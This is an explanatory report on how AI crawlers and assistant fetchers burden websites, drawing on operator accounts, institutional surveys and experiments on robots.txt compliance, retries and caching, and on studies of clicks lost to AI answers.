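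The effect on readers also depends on the cache's rule for discarding pages. Kim and colleagues report that in tests by Zhang and colleagues, three alternatives to plain LRU (discarding the least recently used page) kept the hit rate for human traffic steady even as the overall hit rate fell. A different rule can protect readers from most of the interference, but crawlers' requests for uncached pages still reach the origin server, and the site pays to serve them.

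### Fetching unchanged pages again

More than half of the crawling by bots Cloudflare considers legitimate goes to unchanged pages, so much of the work of serving crawlers gives them nothing new. Cloudflare published the figure on 1 July 2026 and expects it to grow as crawling increases, according to PPC Land. The figure covers search engines as well as AI companies, so the rate for AI crawlers alone could be higher or lower.

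This is consistent with the evidence that crawlers rarely fetch the same page twice in a single pass, because the two findings cover different lengths of time. For that evidence, Wildani and Ahmad cite Common Crawl's monthly collections, in which more than 90% of pages have unique content. A crawler that goes through a site once a month still fetches each page twelve times a year. By the time it returns, the cache has usually discarded its copy of a rarely read page, and the origin server has to build the page again.

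A hypothetical archive has 100,000 pages, of which 2,000 change each month. A crawler that reads the whole archive monthly fetches 98,000 unchanged pages each time. At 100 kilobytes per page, that is 9.8 gigabytes a month for one crawler, and the total grows with every company that does the same.

If a crawler sends a conditional request, a site can answer with a 304 response instead of sending an unchanged page again, but Chen and colleagues found that none of the AI search services they tested sent such requests. Their tests covered fetches made to answer users' questions, so training crawlers may behave differently. A 304 saves more bandwidth than computing, because some sites have to build a page before they can tell whether it has changed.

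Some such fetches are justified, because a crawler can't detect whether a page has changed without requesting it. A news site would rather have a search engine check its front page too often than miss a story. Frequent checks are much less useful for archives and old product pages. Cloudflare had a reason to stress the waste, since it released the figure together with a research programme that would tell AI search services which pages have changed.

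### A worked bill

Mouzeli writes that Wikimedia pays for network traffic, computing, electricity and engineers' time when bots visit, but gives no amounts. A hypothetical bill can illustrate how these items compare.

Suppose that crawlers make 5 million fetches from a site in a 30-day month, and that every one misses the cache. Building each page takes 0.3 seconds of processor time. The site pays an assumed $0.08 per gigabyte sent and $0.05 per hour of one processor core, though real prices vary a great deal. The second line shows the bandwidth cost if the crawlers fetched 5-megabyte media files instead of 100-kilobyte text pages.

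```
Text:       5,000,000 × 100 KB =    500 GB         × $0.08 = $40
Media:      5,000,000 × 5 MB   = 25,000 GB         × $0.08 = $2,000
Processor:  5,000,000 × 0.3 s  =    417 CPU-hours  × $0.05 = $21
```

The site pays $61 a month to send text alone, or about $12 per million pages, which most organisations would hardly notice. Media costs 50 times as much to send because the files are 50 times as large, which helps explain why Wikimedia singled out its images and videos. A site whose hosting plan includes unlimited traffic would pay nothing extra for either, until the traffic filled its connection.

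Timing matters more than the monthly total. Spread evenly over a month, 5 million fetches come to about two a second and keep a little over half of one processor core busy. If they all arrive within an hour, there are 1,389 a second, and the site needs 417 cores. A server with eight cores can build about 27 pages a second, so it would need 52 hours to work through the queue, and readers would have to wait too. In practice, most requests would fail, and the site would be down for everyone.

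The processor time for that hour still costs only $21 if the site can rent 417 cores immediately and release them afterwards, but few small sites can. Keeping the cores available all month would cost $15,000, so most owners accept the risk of an outage or pay someone to detect and block crawlers. A real burst would usually be much smaller than a month's crawling in one hour, but even one a fiftieth that size, about 28 pages a second, would fully occupy the eight-core server.

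A good cache would lower the computing bill. If the cache served 90% of fetches, as it might for human readers, the processor time would fall from 417 hours to 42, and the one-hour burst would need 42 cores. The bandwidth charge might not change, because a CDN that bills by the gigabyte usually charges for delivering cached copies too.

Staff time is easy to leave out because it doesn't appear in server logs. If an engineer who costs $80 an hour spends two working days a month identifying crawlers and adjusting blocks to keep them from taking the site offline, that adds $1,280 a month. This is 32 times the $40 bandwidth bill for text, which an owner could mistake for the full cost after multiplying the bytes in the log by the price of bandwidth.

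## Reports and surveys from site operators

In March 2025, the founder of SourceHut, a small company that hosts software projects, wrote that he was spending between 20% and 100% of his time each week fending off AI crawlers. A single crawler cost Read the Docs, which hosts software documentation, more than $5,000 in bandwidth charges in May 2024. Such accounts include money and working time, which network-wide counts leave out. But operators with a problem are more likely to write about it than operators without one, and many of them could not tell whose crawlers had caused it.

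### Outages and staff time at code hosts

DeVault (2025), in *Please stop externalizing your costs directly into my face*, reported dozens of brief outages a week at SourceHut. He reviewed the site's defences several times a day to keep that number from rising. Important work was delayed by weeks or months, and the defences sometimes misclassified users as bots. The crawlers requested some of the pages that take a code host the most computation to produce, such as those that show who last changed each line of a file.

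DeVault says the crawlers were collecting text for large language models, but he gives no evidence of who ran them. They used random user agents that overlapped with those of real browsers. They came from tens of thousands of IP addresses, mostly home connections, and no address made more than one request in any period he measured. This suggests that whoever ran them wanted to avoid detection, but that could be an AI company, a firm that sells data to AI companies, or somebody else. Automated clients had also burdened SourceHut before the AI crawlers came. DeVault complains that Google's servers for the programming language Go copied terabytes of code from the site all day, every day.

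Other operators also struggled to keep their sites running. Around the start of 2025, Jonathan Corbet, editor of the Linux news site LWN, wrote that he would have to build active defences just to keep the site online. An administrator replied that they had blocked a batch of traffic that morning to keep pagure.io, a code host run by the Linux project Fedora, usable. The Apache Software Foundation's *Inside Infra August 2025* (2025) lists more downtime among the effects of AI scraping, along with alerts "at all hours of the day and night" for a small staff.

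The most detailed figures come from git.kernel.org, which publishes the source code of the Linux kernel. Konstantin Ryabitsev, one of its administrators, wrote in late summer 2026 that 14 to 16 of the site's 90 processor cores were constantly building web pages for scrapers, which he rounds up to 20% of capacity, according to It's FOSS's *AI Crawlers Are Bleeding The Linux Kernel Repo's Compute Power*. The software developer Willison (2026) quotes a summary in which Ryabitsev says scrapers use more processor time than all legitimate visitors combined, including programmers who download the code.

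Much of this work is unnecessary, because anyone can download the kernel's whole history in one operation, called a clone, which takes the server about 200 seconds of processor time. Fetching a separate web page for each of the 1.48 million recorded changes takes about 280 hours, or 5,000 times as long. The server also holds 922 forks (variant copies of the project), and a scraper can fetch the same pages from each one.

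These figures are consistent with one another. Spread over 1.48 million pages, 280 hours comes to 0.68 seconds per page. Borisov, in *Kernel.org Battles AI Crawlers Generating Millions of Daily Requests*, reports that the site gets about 6 million requests a day for such pages and blocks about two-thirds of them. The remaining 2 million would keep about 16 cores busy:

```
2,000,000 pages × 0.68 seconds
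------------------------------ = 15.7 cores
    86,400 seconds in a day
```

Fifteen cores would cost $540 a month at the $0.05 per core-hour assumed in the hypothetical bill above. In another post, Ryabitsev says the scraping isn't overwhelming the servers and compares it to background radiation. He also apologises for being slow to answer email while he looks for a way to deal with the scraping, so here too staff time may be the larger cost.

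### Clients that nobody can identify

Ryabitsev can only guess afterwards which clients were scrapers. He looks at the age of the changes an address requested, where they came from and which supporting files it fetched. By then it is too late to block the address, because he finds that a scraper's address typically makes three to five requests and never returns. He called his count of about 7 million bot requests a day a "guesstimate". The traffic he considers legitimate also includes many bots, such as those that check links or look up security flaws.

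He assumes the scrapers belong to companies training AI models. When someone in the discussion asked where the traffic came from, another participant called AI training "a best guess based on limited available information".

Fedora's administrators could also only guess how the traffic reached them. In *Scrapers and ideas for how to deal with them*, Kevin Fenzi suggested that someone might offer a free browser plugin, perhaps one that claims to be a VPN, with terms that let the maker use each person's browser. The maker could then gather hundreds of thousands of these browsers and sell access to anyone who wants to scrape a site. Corbet similarly blames software inside apps on people's devices, and names Bright Data as an example of a company in this business.

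If this is right, only the seller knows who the customer is. DeVault, Ryabitsev and Fenzi each have good evidence of large-scale scraping, but none of them traces it to a particular AI company. The timing supports their suspicion of AI companies, since complaints multiplied as those companies were looking for more text and code to train on. But a well-funded AI developer could clone the Linux kernel in minutes instead of scraping it, so some of this traffic may come from careless operators further down the supply chain.

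Fedora was still dealing with the problem in June 2026, when an administrator gave a talk on it titled *scrapers gotta scrape scrape scrape*. But the person who started Fedora's discussion thread also wrote there that things were not "entirely dire" because the team had already done a lot to limit the load.

### Read the Docs

Read the Docs had better evidence, because the crawlers visiting its site identified themselves. *AI crawlers need to be more respectful* (2024) describes one that downloaded 73 terabytes of zipped documentation in May 2024, including almost 10 terabytes in a single day. This cost Read the Docs just over $5,000, or about 7 cents per gigabyte.

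A bug made the crawler download the same files repeatedly, in some cases hundreds of times. One file had not changed since 2021, but the crawler never checked whether it had. Read the Docs' own configuration added to the bill, because an old redirect sent the crawler to an address that the site's CDN did not cache. The company that ran the crawler, which Read the Docs doesn't name, responded quickly and repaid the bandwidth charges.

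In June 2024, a client using the name of Facebook's content downloader downloaded another 10 terabytes from Read the Docs. Read the Docs thought an outsider was probably using the tool to copy its files, but could not rule out that Meta was collecting data for AI. An email to the contact address in the user agent bounced, and Facebook never replied to any others.

Read the Docs then temporarily blocked every bot that Cloudflare classified as an AI crawler, and downloads of its files fell by 75%, from about 800 gigabytes a day to 200. Few other operators have a before-and-after comparison, which is stronger evidence than a guess based on traffic patterns. Read the Docs estimated that the traffic would cost about $1,500 a month if all of it reached the origin server. This estimate is a better guide to the continuing cost of AI crawlers than the $5,000, which came from a bug and which the company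 repaid.

Read the Docs now welcomes crawlers that identify themselves and generally make fewer than four requests a second. It asks them to download no more than one zipped file a second.

### PatronView

PatronView's founder, Nick Gray, scraped public documents to compile its database of donors to American museums and other cultural institutions. The site has 1.5 million pages. During one week in August 2026, its server delivered 1.28 million full pages, while its analytics software counted 5,977 page views by people. Gray's account appears in PPC Land's *PatronView blocks Amazon's AI crawler after 117,000 daily page reads*.

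In one week of June 2026, Anthropic's Claude-SearchBot fetched 420,680 pages from PatronView, and Gray counted 12 visitors from it, or about 35,000 pages per visitor. After he blocked the crawler, its requests fell from about 60,000 a day to 25.

The ratio is uncertain because it is based on only 12 visitors, and six more would have lowered it to about 23,000:1. PPC Land also reports that the 12 visitors arrived through Claude-User, which fetches pages in response to users' requests, so it is unclear whether Gray counted people who clicked a link or pages that Claude fetched for them.

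PatronView also gets unusually few visitors per page from ordinary search engines. Its ratios for Google and Microsoft were about 12 times those on Radar:

| Crawler on PatronView | Pages per visitor | Radar's ratio for the company, May–July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Googlebot | 46 | 3.8–3.9 |
| Bingbot | 406 | 35 (July) |
| Claude-SearchBot | 35,000 | 1,913–12,873 |

If the same factor of 12 applied to Anthropic, a site with an average audience would have had a ratio of about 2,900:1, which is within Radar's range. Much of the 35,000:1 ratio may therefore arise because the site has many pages that few people look for. But Claude-SearchBot is a search crawler, so the fact that training never sends visitors can't explain Anthropic's ratio.

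Amazon's search crawler, Amzn-SearchBot, made more requests, about 117,000 a day. It supplies Amazon's shopping assistant Rufus and its voice assistant Alexa, and Gray expected that it would never send him a visitor. After he blocked it in early August, it still made 43,150 requests in one 24-hour period. PPC Land quotes no reply from Anthropic or Amazon.

PatronView's heaviest traffic came from clients that didn't name a company. On 22 April 2026 the site received 3.6 million requests, about 31 times Amazon's daily figure, from 361,844 IP addresses, mostly in China. Gray blocked all traffic from China the next day, and later from Vietnam and Singapore. He lost few readers, since 95.9% of his search visitors were in the United States. In late July, more traffic came from American home connections, which a country block could not stop. The number of addresses rose from about 18,000 a day to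 124,000. Gray attributes this traffic to a rented network of home connections, but he doesn't know who rented it.

PatronView normally costs about $90 a month to run, but one period of heavy scraping raised the bill by roughly 500%, to about $540. Gray calls the traffic only a nuisance because most bot requests get a cached copy, but says it would threaten the site's existence on a host that charged for processor time and bandwidth.

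### Smaller costs and other causes

Some operators solved the problem with simple changes. Bots overloaded two small sites belonging to Willison (2025), who added servers to get the sites running again but didn't want to keep paying for the extra servers. He saw in the logs that the bots were working through endless combinations of filters on the same tables, so he switched the filters off. In July 2026, the Haskell Foundation (2026), which supports the Haskell programming language, found bots making requests that seemed designed to avoid its cache. A "very simple mitigation" reduced what had been its largest source of outgoing traffic. Neither attributed the requests to AI companies.

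Automated builds at GNOME, which makes a desktop for Linux, caused part of a cost that the press linked to scrapers. To save bandwidth, the project temporarily redirected code downloads by logged-out users to copies on GitHub. Phoronix's *GNOME Infrastructure Now Battling Bots & AI Scrapers Using Fastly* presented this as a step against bots and scrapers. But in *GNOME GitLab Git traffic caching*, GNOME's administrator, Veri (2026), attributes the traffic to the project's own builds, hundreds of which run at once, with many downloading the same code. GNOME dropped the redirect once it began caching those downloads.

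GNOME also had trouble with scrapers. It had been using a tool called Anubis to block them, and in 2026 it announced that it would move this work to Fastly, a GNOME sponsor. Veri names data transfer as one of GNOME's largest costs, but his account does not show how much of the transfer AI crawlers caused.

### Surveys of museums, libraries and repositories

Two surveys from April 2025 covered crawler traffic at groups of institutions. The GLAM-E Lab, which works to open up the collections of galleries, libraries, archives and museums, sent a short questionnaire to professional mailing lists. It received 43 responses from institutions in Europe, North America and Oceania, ranging from national libraries to small community organisations. Some respondents were companies that host collections for several institutions. The lab followed up with nine live interviews and eight by email.

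Weinberg, in *Are AI Bots Knocking Cultural Heritage Offline?*, reports the results:

| Response | Institutions | Share of 43 |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic had recently increased | 39 | 91% |
| Increase attributed to AI training bots | 27 | 63% |
| Bots possibly contributing to the increase | 7 | 16% |

The respondents themselves attributed the traffic to AI. Some bots identified themselves, but others tried to hide their origin, and few institutions had tracked bots before a crisis. Many noticed the growth only when it took their collections offline. Respondents were also asked specifically about bots that build AI training datasets, which may have encouraged them to blame those bots. Some had seen bot traffic rising since 2021, before ChatGPT was released.

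The bots' effect on an institution depended heavily on its resources. Weinberg notes that some of the richest institutions run their own servers with practically unlimited bandwidth and can serve any number of bots without worrying about the cost. Others use systems so fragile that they crash regularly even without bots.

The Confederation of Open Access Repositories (COAR) surveyed its members, who run free online archives of research, the same month. *The impact of AI bots and crawlers on open repositories* (Shearer and Walk, 2025) reports 66 responses, 44 of them from Europe, the United States and Canada and only two from Africa. About 90% of respondents said they frequently encountered aggressive bots, often weekly, and that these led to slowdowns and outages, according to Knowledgespeak's *COAR forms task force to address disruptive AI Bots in repositories*.

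Knowledgespeak describes these crawlers as "often assumed to be AI bots", which is a fair summary of the evidence. The Open Scholarship Policy Observatory says the worst of them are often indistinguishable from a deliberate attempt to overwhelm a server. Knowledgespeak's *COAR survey highlights disruption caused by AI bots in open repositories* reports that some repositories responded by restricting machine access and accidentally shut out services that index research and help people find it.

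Weinberg warns that the GLAM-E results almost certainly have a "strong response bias", because institutions with bot trouble were more likely to answer. Suppose a survey reaches 400 institutions, of which 100 have had trouble. If 30 of those 100 reply, but only 12 of the other 300 do, then 71% of the replies report trouble, although only 25% of the institutions have had any. The GLAM-E and COAR percentages could similarly overstate the share of all museums or repositories affected.

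There is also a smaller bias in the other direction. Few institutions tracked bots until something broke, so those whose servers stayed up may be paying for a lot of crawler traffic without noticing.

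## Experiments on how AI bots treat robots.txt, errors and caching rules

In tests between September and November 2026, Anthropic's user-triggered fetcher read a site's robots.txt before requesting pages, while OpenAI's never requested the file. Training crawlers are more consistent. In an earlier experiment, GPTBot, ClaudeBot and most other crawlers from large companies obeyed robots.txt, though ByteDance's did not. The researchers ran their own test sites, so they knew which rules applied to each bot. In many tests they also prompted an assistant to fetch a page, so they knew whose bot made the request. Most of the operators in the previous section could not find that out.

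### Sites that banned AI crawlers

Liu, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Somesite I Used To Crawl*, built two small websites. One site's robots.txt banned all crawlers with a single rule, and the other's banned AI crawlers by name. The researchers linked to the sites from their own web pages and recorded which crawlers visited between September 2024 and March 2025. They presented the results at the Internet Measurement Conference in October 2025.

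Nine AI crawlers visited without being prompted:

| Behaviour | Crawlers |
|---|---|
| Obeyed the ban | Amazonbot, Applebot, CCBot, ClaudeBot, GPTBot, Meta-ExternalAgent, OAI-SearchBot |
| Read robots.txt but fetched pages anyway | Bytespider (ByteDance) |
| Visited without reading robots.txt | ChatGPT-User (one visit) |

The result for OAI-SearchBot is less certain, because the paper's summary table lists its behaviour as untested. PerplexityBot never visited the sites. The sites were new and held only basic text and images, so ignoring the ban would have gained a crawler little.

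In November 2024, the researchers asked AI assistants to fetch pages from the same sites. The built-in fetchers of ChatGPT and Meta's assistant requested robots.txt and obeyed its ban. They also tested 23 fetchers from third-party apps that work inside ChatGPT. Only one read and obeyed the file, 20 never requested it, one usually skipped it, and one requested it incorrectly because of a bug. Asking ChatGPT to read a page can therefore trigger a fetch by a company the site owner may not know.

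Meta's fetches for users arrived under the names FacebookExternalHit and Meta-ExternalAgent, although Meta's documentation lists a separate name for them, Meta-ExternalFetcher. Meta-ExternalAgent also collects training data, so a site that blocked it to stay out of training would have blocked some fetches for users too.

Another experiment presented at the same conference compared stricter and more lenient rules. *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues, 2026) describes how the researchers put controlled robots.txt files on their own servers and measured how often bots that identify themselves read and obeyed them. Bots complied less as the rules became stricter. Chen and colleagues report that AI search crawlers rarely checked the file at all. Bots that gather data for search engine optimisation complied most, search engines' crawlers were among the worst, and AI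 assistants and training crawlers fell in between. Impostors using another bot's name may have committed some of the violations.

Part of the fall in compliance could occur simply because stricter rules disallow more pages. For example, a bot that never reads robots.txt and fetches every page of a 100-page site will comply on 99% of its fetches if the file disallows one page, and on none if it disallows the whole site. A lower compliance rate under a stricter rule therefore doesn't prove that bots read the rule and disobeyed it.

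The November 2024 finding for ChatGPT-User is now out of date. Cui, Zha and colleagues studied 18 bots that serve language models and, in a paper presented in October 2025, reported cases in which ChatGPT-User fetched restricted content. On 9 December 2025, OpenAI removed from its documentation the statement that ChatGPT-User followed robots.txt, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI revises ChatGPT crawler documentation with significant policy changes*. The bot's behaviour may therefore have changed before the documentation did.

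### The KAUST experiment

The most recent results come from *Fetch, Read, Reuse*. Chen and colleagues at KAUST, a university in Saudi Arabia, tested the fetchers behind AI assistants from 15 September to 10 November 2026. They ran two websites with the same pages, one behind Cloudflare with caching turned off and the other answering requests directly. Comparing the two showed that Cloudflare's CDN affected the results only for two kinds of simulated fault.

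A typical test had four steps:

1. The researchers created a new page containing secret codes, which a model could not guess or remember from training.
2. They gave an assistant the page's address, with a tag for that service at the end, and asked for one of the codes.
3. They searched the site's log for requests to that address. Only one service had received it, so any such request had to come from that service, whatever user agent it gave.
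4. They checked the code in the answer, which showed whether the assistant had read the page and, if the page had changed, which version it had used.

To test whether an assistant stored copies of pages, the researchers asked it for a different code from the same page. If it gave the right code and no new request appeared in the log, it had kept a copy.

Most of the tests used the APIs of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The researchers repeated some of them by hand in ten consumer apps, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity. They reported the results for Google's API separately because it often failed to read their pages.

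| | OpenAI | Anthropic | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| User agent | ChatGPT-User | Claude-User | An ordinary browser's |
| Requested robots.txt | No | Yes | No request seen |
| Median requests per question | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Requests after a 500 error | 3–8 | 1 | 5–7 |
| Requests after a 403 or 404 | 1 | 1 | 4–14 |
| Redirects followed in an endless loop | 1 | 9 | 57–77 |

Claude-User requested robots.txt at most a second before fetching its first page, then reused the rules for about an hour. A site owner who adds a ban may have to wait that long before Claude-User fetches the new rules.

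The test sites' robots.txt allowed every crawler, so the experiment shows which fetchers read the file but not which would disobey a ban. The paper states that OpenAI and xAI "do not honor" robots.txt, but the experiment found only that their fetchers did not request it. This result is less certain for xAI than for OpenAI. Robots.txt has the same address on every site, so the researchers could not add a tag to the address, and they could not have recognized a request that xAI sent under a browser's name.

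Of the ten consumer apps, one requested robots.txt before its first page and five did not. The evidence was unclear for two, and the other two never fetched the page.

xAI's fetcher used 7,774 IP addresses for 8,286 requests. In a random sample of 100 requests, 62 came from the networks of internet or phone providers and 38 from hosting companies. Some of the 62 may still have come from data centres, because many telecoms companies also sell hosting.

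This traffic resembles what DeVault saw at SourceHut, where tens of thousands of addresses made one request each with browser user agents. The KAUST results show that such requests can come from a well-known AI company, which several operators had suspected but couldn't prove. They don't show that xAI scraped SourceHut, and they concern single pages fetched for a user rather than bulk collection.

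### Errors and retries

A 500 error means something went wrong on the server, perhaps only briefly, so retrying is reasonable. Retrying after a 403 (refusal) or 404 (missing page) normally returns the same error. OpenAI's fetcher retried after 500 errors but not after 403s or 404s. Anthropic's made a single request in almost every case, and xAI's sent several at once whether or not the page returned an error.

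If a site fails with a 500 error while each service handles 100 questions about it, Anthropic's fetcher will make about 100 requests, OpenAI's at least 300 and xAI's 500 to 700. The paper's main table gives a range of three to eight requests per question for OpenAI, but a fuller table in the appendix gives three to four. For xAI's requests after a 403 or 404, the maximum is 14 in the main table and seven in the appendix.

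An overloaded server can send a Retry-After header, which specifies how long a client should wait before retrying. The researchers set it to ten seconds on both 503 (service unavailable) and 429 (too many requests) errors. None of the services waited ten seconds and then retried. OpenAI's fetcher retried too early after the 503 and gave up after the 429, Anthropic's gave up both times, and xAI's sent its usual burst of requests. Giving up adds no load, so only OpenAI's early retries and xAI's bursts would make an overload worse.

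When a service gives up on a page, the page's content doesn't reach the answer. After the researchers repaired a page, Anthropic's service did not request it again while they kept asking about it, for up to about 11 hours, and its answers continued to describe the page as broken. OpenAI's service waited about 25 minutes before trying again, and even then 70% of its answers repeated the old error. xAI's service quickly detected the repair after a 503 or 403 error, but not after a 404. A site that blocks one of these fetchers by mistake may therefore be missing from its answers for hours after the owner removes the block.

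### Pages fetched but not read

Some content the sites sent never reached the model. OpenAI's service downloaded Markdown, XML, CSV and Word files, then rejected them as unsupported. When the researchers served identical text under different format labels, the service accepted or rejected it based only on the label. None of the three services read text that a page adds with JavaScript. They also ignored JSON-LD, a block of structured data found on about 40% of the popular homepages in the study.

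xAI's service read only the first half megabyte of a page but downloaded all of it. With a median of six requests per question, a site would send about 12 megabytes for one question about a 2-megabyte page, and the answer would draw on half a megabyte. OpenAI's and Anthropic's services read pages of that size to the end.

### Copies shared between users

Some AI assistants store a page they fetch for one user and reuse it to answer others. In the API tests, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI answered a different customer's question from the stored copy every time. Among the consumer apps, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral's Le Chat shared copies between accounts in every run, and xAI's Grok did so in two runs out of three. Gemini reused a page only for the same account, while DeepSeek, Qwen and Meta AI fetched it again for each question.

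Websites can use the Cache-Control header to limit how saved copies of their pages are reused. The value "no-store" forbids keeping a copy, "private" forbids sharing one between users, and "max-age=60" lets a cache reuse the page for 60 seconds. The researchers tried 19 settings and asked about each page again over the next 80 minutes. OpenAI's service fetched every page again after about 30 minutes, whatever the header, and xAI's fetched none of them again.

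Anthropic's service also ignored the header at first, but from 17 October 2026 it refetched pages marked "no-store" for each question. It still reused pages marked "private". On a public website it followed "no-store" less reliably, often answering from a copy more than ten days old.

When the researchers changed a page, OpenAI's answers included the new text after about 30 minutes, while Anthropic's and xAI's could stay out of date for a day or more. TollBit's *State of the AI Bots* (2025) reported similar differences a year earlier, with ChatGPT keeping copies for 30 minutes and Claude for more than 16 days.

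When an AI service answers several users from one shared copy of a page, it puts less load on the site, but the site's operator can't see how often the page is used. Suppose people ask an assistant about the same page once a minute for a day, and 14 of them click through to the site. The table compares a service that fetches the page for every question with one that keeps a shared copy for 30 minutes.

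| | New fetch each time | Shared 30-minute copy |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered from the page | 1,440 | 1,440 |
| Fetches in the site's log | 1,440 | 48 |
| Visitors | 14 | 14 |
| Fetches per visitor | 103 | 3.4 |

The shared copy saves the site 1,392 requests. The owner can't tell from the log whether the 48 fetches served 48 answers or 1,440, and a publisher who charges for each fetch would be paid for only one answer in 30. The number of fetches per visitor also falls by a factor of 30, even though the assistant sends no more visitors than before. A low ratio for a user-triggered fetcher can therefore result from shared copies as well as from users who often click through to the site.

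Only the AI companies can see how often they reuse a fetched page for more than one user, so it is unknown how much this reduces load in practice. Reuse doesn't reduce load for pages that only one person asks about.

A page that the log shows as fetched may not have reached the person who asked. After Chen and colleagues updated a page or repaired an error, about 60% of OpenAI's answers to follow-up questions still used the old version, even though OpenAI's fetcher had downloaded the new one during the same question. They suggest that the service answers from its stored copy while the fetch refreshes that copy for the next question, but they can't confirm this from outside OpenAI.

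The results may not apply to established sites, which AI companies might treat differently from the two new test sites. Most conditions had only three to six runs, and bots' behaviour can change quickly, as Anthropic's did in October.

### Cloudflare's test of Perplexity

In August 2025, Cloudflare accused Perplexity of evading crawling restrictions, based on a test with sites whose robots.txt disallowed Perplexity's declared crawler. According to Chowdhury's summary of Cloudflare's findings, Perplexity fetched the pages anyway, using undeclared user agents and changing networks. Perplexity disputed this, saying that Cloudflare had mistaken another company's traffic for Perplexity's and that fetching a page to answer a user's question is different from crawling.

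These replies address two separate points, one of fact and one of policy. A test like the one at KAUST, with a unique address for each question, could largely settle whose traffic it was. Perplexity's position on whether a site's ban should cover a fetch made for a user would matter even if Cloudflare had identified the traffic correctly. Cloudflare also has a commercial interest in findings like this one.

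TollBit had raised a similar suspicion about Perplexity at the end of 2024, because sites that blocked Perplexity kept receiving visitors from it. This evidence is weaker, since Perplexity could have used older copies of those pages to link to them, or found their addresses through another company's index.

### Counts of disallowed fetches

TollBit counts how often AI bots fetch pages that its publisher customers disallow in robots.txt. Unlike the experiments, its counts cover many real sites, but the company sells a paywall for bots, so it has an interest in showing that robots.txt is not enough.

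The share of AI bot requests that went to disallowed pages rose from 3.3% in the last quarter of 2024 to 13.26% in the second quarter of 2025. TollBit counted more than 26 million such requests in March 2025. By the end of 2025 the share was about 30% overall and 42% for ChatGPT-User, according to TechRadar's *AI bot web traffic is closing in on human usage, experts warn*. Other press coverage gave a different figure.

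The share of requests that break robots.txt rules can rise because more sites ban bots, even if the bots behave as before. Suppose a bot ignores robots.txt and makes one request to each of 100 sites. If three sites ban it, 3% of its requests break a rule, and if ten more add a ban, 13% do. Publishers were taking more measures against AI bots in this period, so new bans probably account for part of the increase. OpenAI changed its policy for ChatGPT-User only in December 2025, too late to explain most of the increase.

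According to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Says Robots.txt May Not Apply To ChatGPT’s Fetch Bot*, TollBit's report for the first half of 2026 found that about 15% of identified AI page-fetchers reached disallowed pages on European sites. This is a share of fetchers, so it can't be compared with the earlier shares of requests. ChatGPT-User, Bytespider and Youbot (the crawler of the AI search company You.com) each reached disallowed pages on nearly half of the European sites that had banned them by name, and ChatGPT-User did so on the most sites.

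PPC Land's *15% of AI page fetchers in Europe reached disallowed URLs, TollBit finds* (2026) points out that ChatGPT-User is also the fetcher that the most sites disallow, and that a bot can break a ban only on sites that have one. A low count of violations may show only that few site owners have heard of a bot. Only 9% of the European sites disallowed Claude-User, and Mehri and colleagues found that 5 of 569 startup websites blocked any user-triggered fetcher.

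TollBit counts every request to a disallowed page as a bypass, even if the bot's operator never promised to follow robots.txt for that kind of fetch. The count therefore includes both broken promises, such as a training crawler ignoring a ban its operator says it respects, and fetches that the operator openly exempts. It may also include requests from bots posing as the operator's crawler.

### Does robots.txt cover a fetch that a person asked for?

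OpenAI says robots.txt rules may not apply to ChatGPT-User because a user initiates its actions, while Anthropic stated in February 2026 that all three of its main bots, including Claude-User, respect the file.

Perplexity and Google take the same position as OpenAI. Google added Google-Agent to its list of exempt fetchers in March 2026. Chen and colleagues report that xAI's documentation does not cover the question.

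The robots.txt standard, RFC 9309, sets out rules for crawlers, which it describes as automated clients. It doesn't address fetches that a user triggers, so it doesn't settle the dispute over whether those fetches should follow robots.txt.

The case for an exemption rests on a comparison with browsers. A browser doesn't check robots.txt when someone types in an address, and the site owner doesn't expect it to. Someone who pastes the same address into ChatGPT and asks for a summary has made the same choice to read that page. Requiring the assistant to check the file would let a site refuse readers because of the software they use.

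Chen and colleagues note that a browser shows the page to the person, whereas an assistant passes it to software, which arguably brings the fetch under robots.txt. The assistant's user may see none of the page's advertising and never learn who wrote it. The study's results on shared copies strengthen this argument, since an assistant can use a page fetched for one person to answer other people's questions for a day or more, which doesn't happen with a browser's private copy.

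The browser comparison also fits some fetches better than others. Chen and colleagues cite a study by Sayyid-Ali, Khan and Bhatti in which one question could trigger 10 to 40 fetches. In such cases, the person asks the question but the software chooses the pages, much as a search crawler does. An exemption limited to addresses supplied by the user would fit the comparison more closely, but a site can't tell from the request whether the user supplied the address. Every question in the KAUST tests on the researchers' own sites included the page's address, so those tests covered only the cases where an exemption is easiest to defend.

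Because of this disagreement, site owners can't be sure that a robots.txt ban on ChatGPT-User will work. Search Engine Journal warns that a site that disallows both ChatGPT-User and OAI-SearchBot drops out of ChatGPT's search answers, because OpenAI honours the ban on OAI-SearchBot, while ChatGPT-User may still fetch its pages. An owner who wants to keep ChatGPT-User out has to block its requests at the server or CDN. This is possible because its requests include its name and OpenAI publishes its IP addresses. xAI's fetcher is much harder to block because it uses a browser's name and a new IP address for almost every request.

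## Studies of visits lost to AI answers and to blocking AI crawlers

People click about 38% fewer ordinary links when Google shows an AI Overview, according to a randomised experiment from early 2026. The effect of blocking AI crawlers is much less certain. Large news publishers that blocked them seem to have lost about 7% of their weekly visits within six weeks, but after about 20 weeks the estimated loss was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero.

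Visits lost to AI answers are separate from visits lost by blocking AI crawlers. A site that blocks OpenAI's or Anthropic's crawlers can still lose clicks to Google's AI Overviews, which rely on Googlebot. The crawl-to-refer ratio measures neither loss, because it doesn't show how many visits the site would have had without AI answers or blocking.

### What people click on Google

Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) reports on the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. They made 68,879 different Google searches, of which 18% produced an AI Overview.

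| What people did next | With an AI Overview | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked an ordinary result | 8% | 15% |
| Clicked a link in the overview | 1% | |
| Ended their browsing session | 26% | 16% |

The gap could partly reflect what people were searching for. Google showed overviews for 60% of searches that began with a question word, but for only 8% of those with one or two words. Someone who asks how tall a mountain is may not click a link even without an overview, while someone who types the name of a shop probably wants to visit its site.

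Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, reanalyzed the same data with a statistical model that accounted for the length and form of each query and for each person's habits. For a two-word query, the odds of a click were still about half as high with an overview as without one. The gap was somewhat smaller for longer queries. The model doesn't include a query's topic, and the researchers say they can't claim that the overviews caused the difference.

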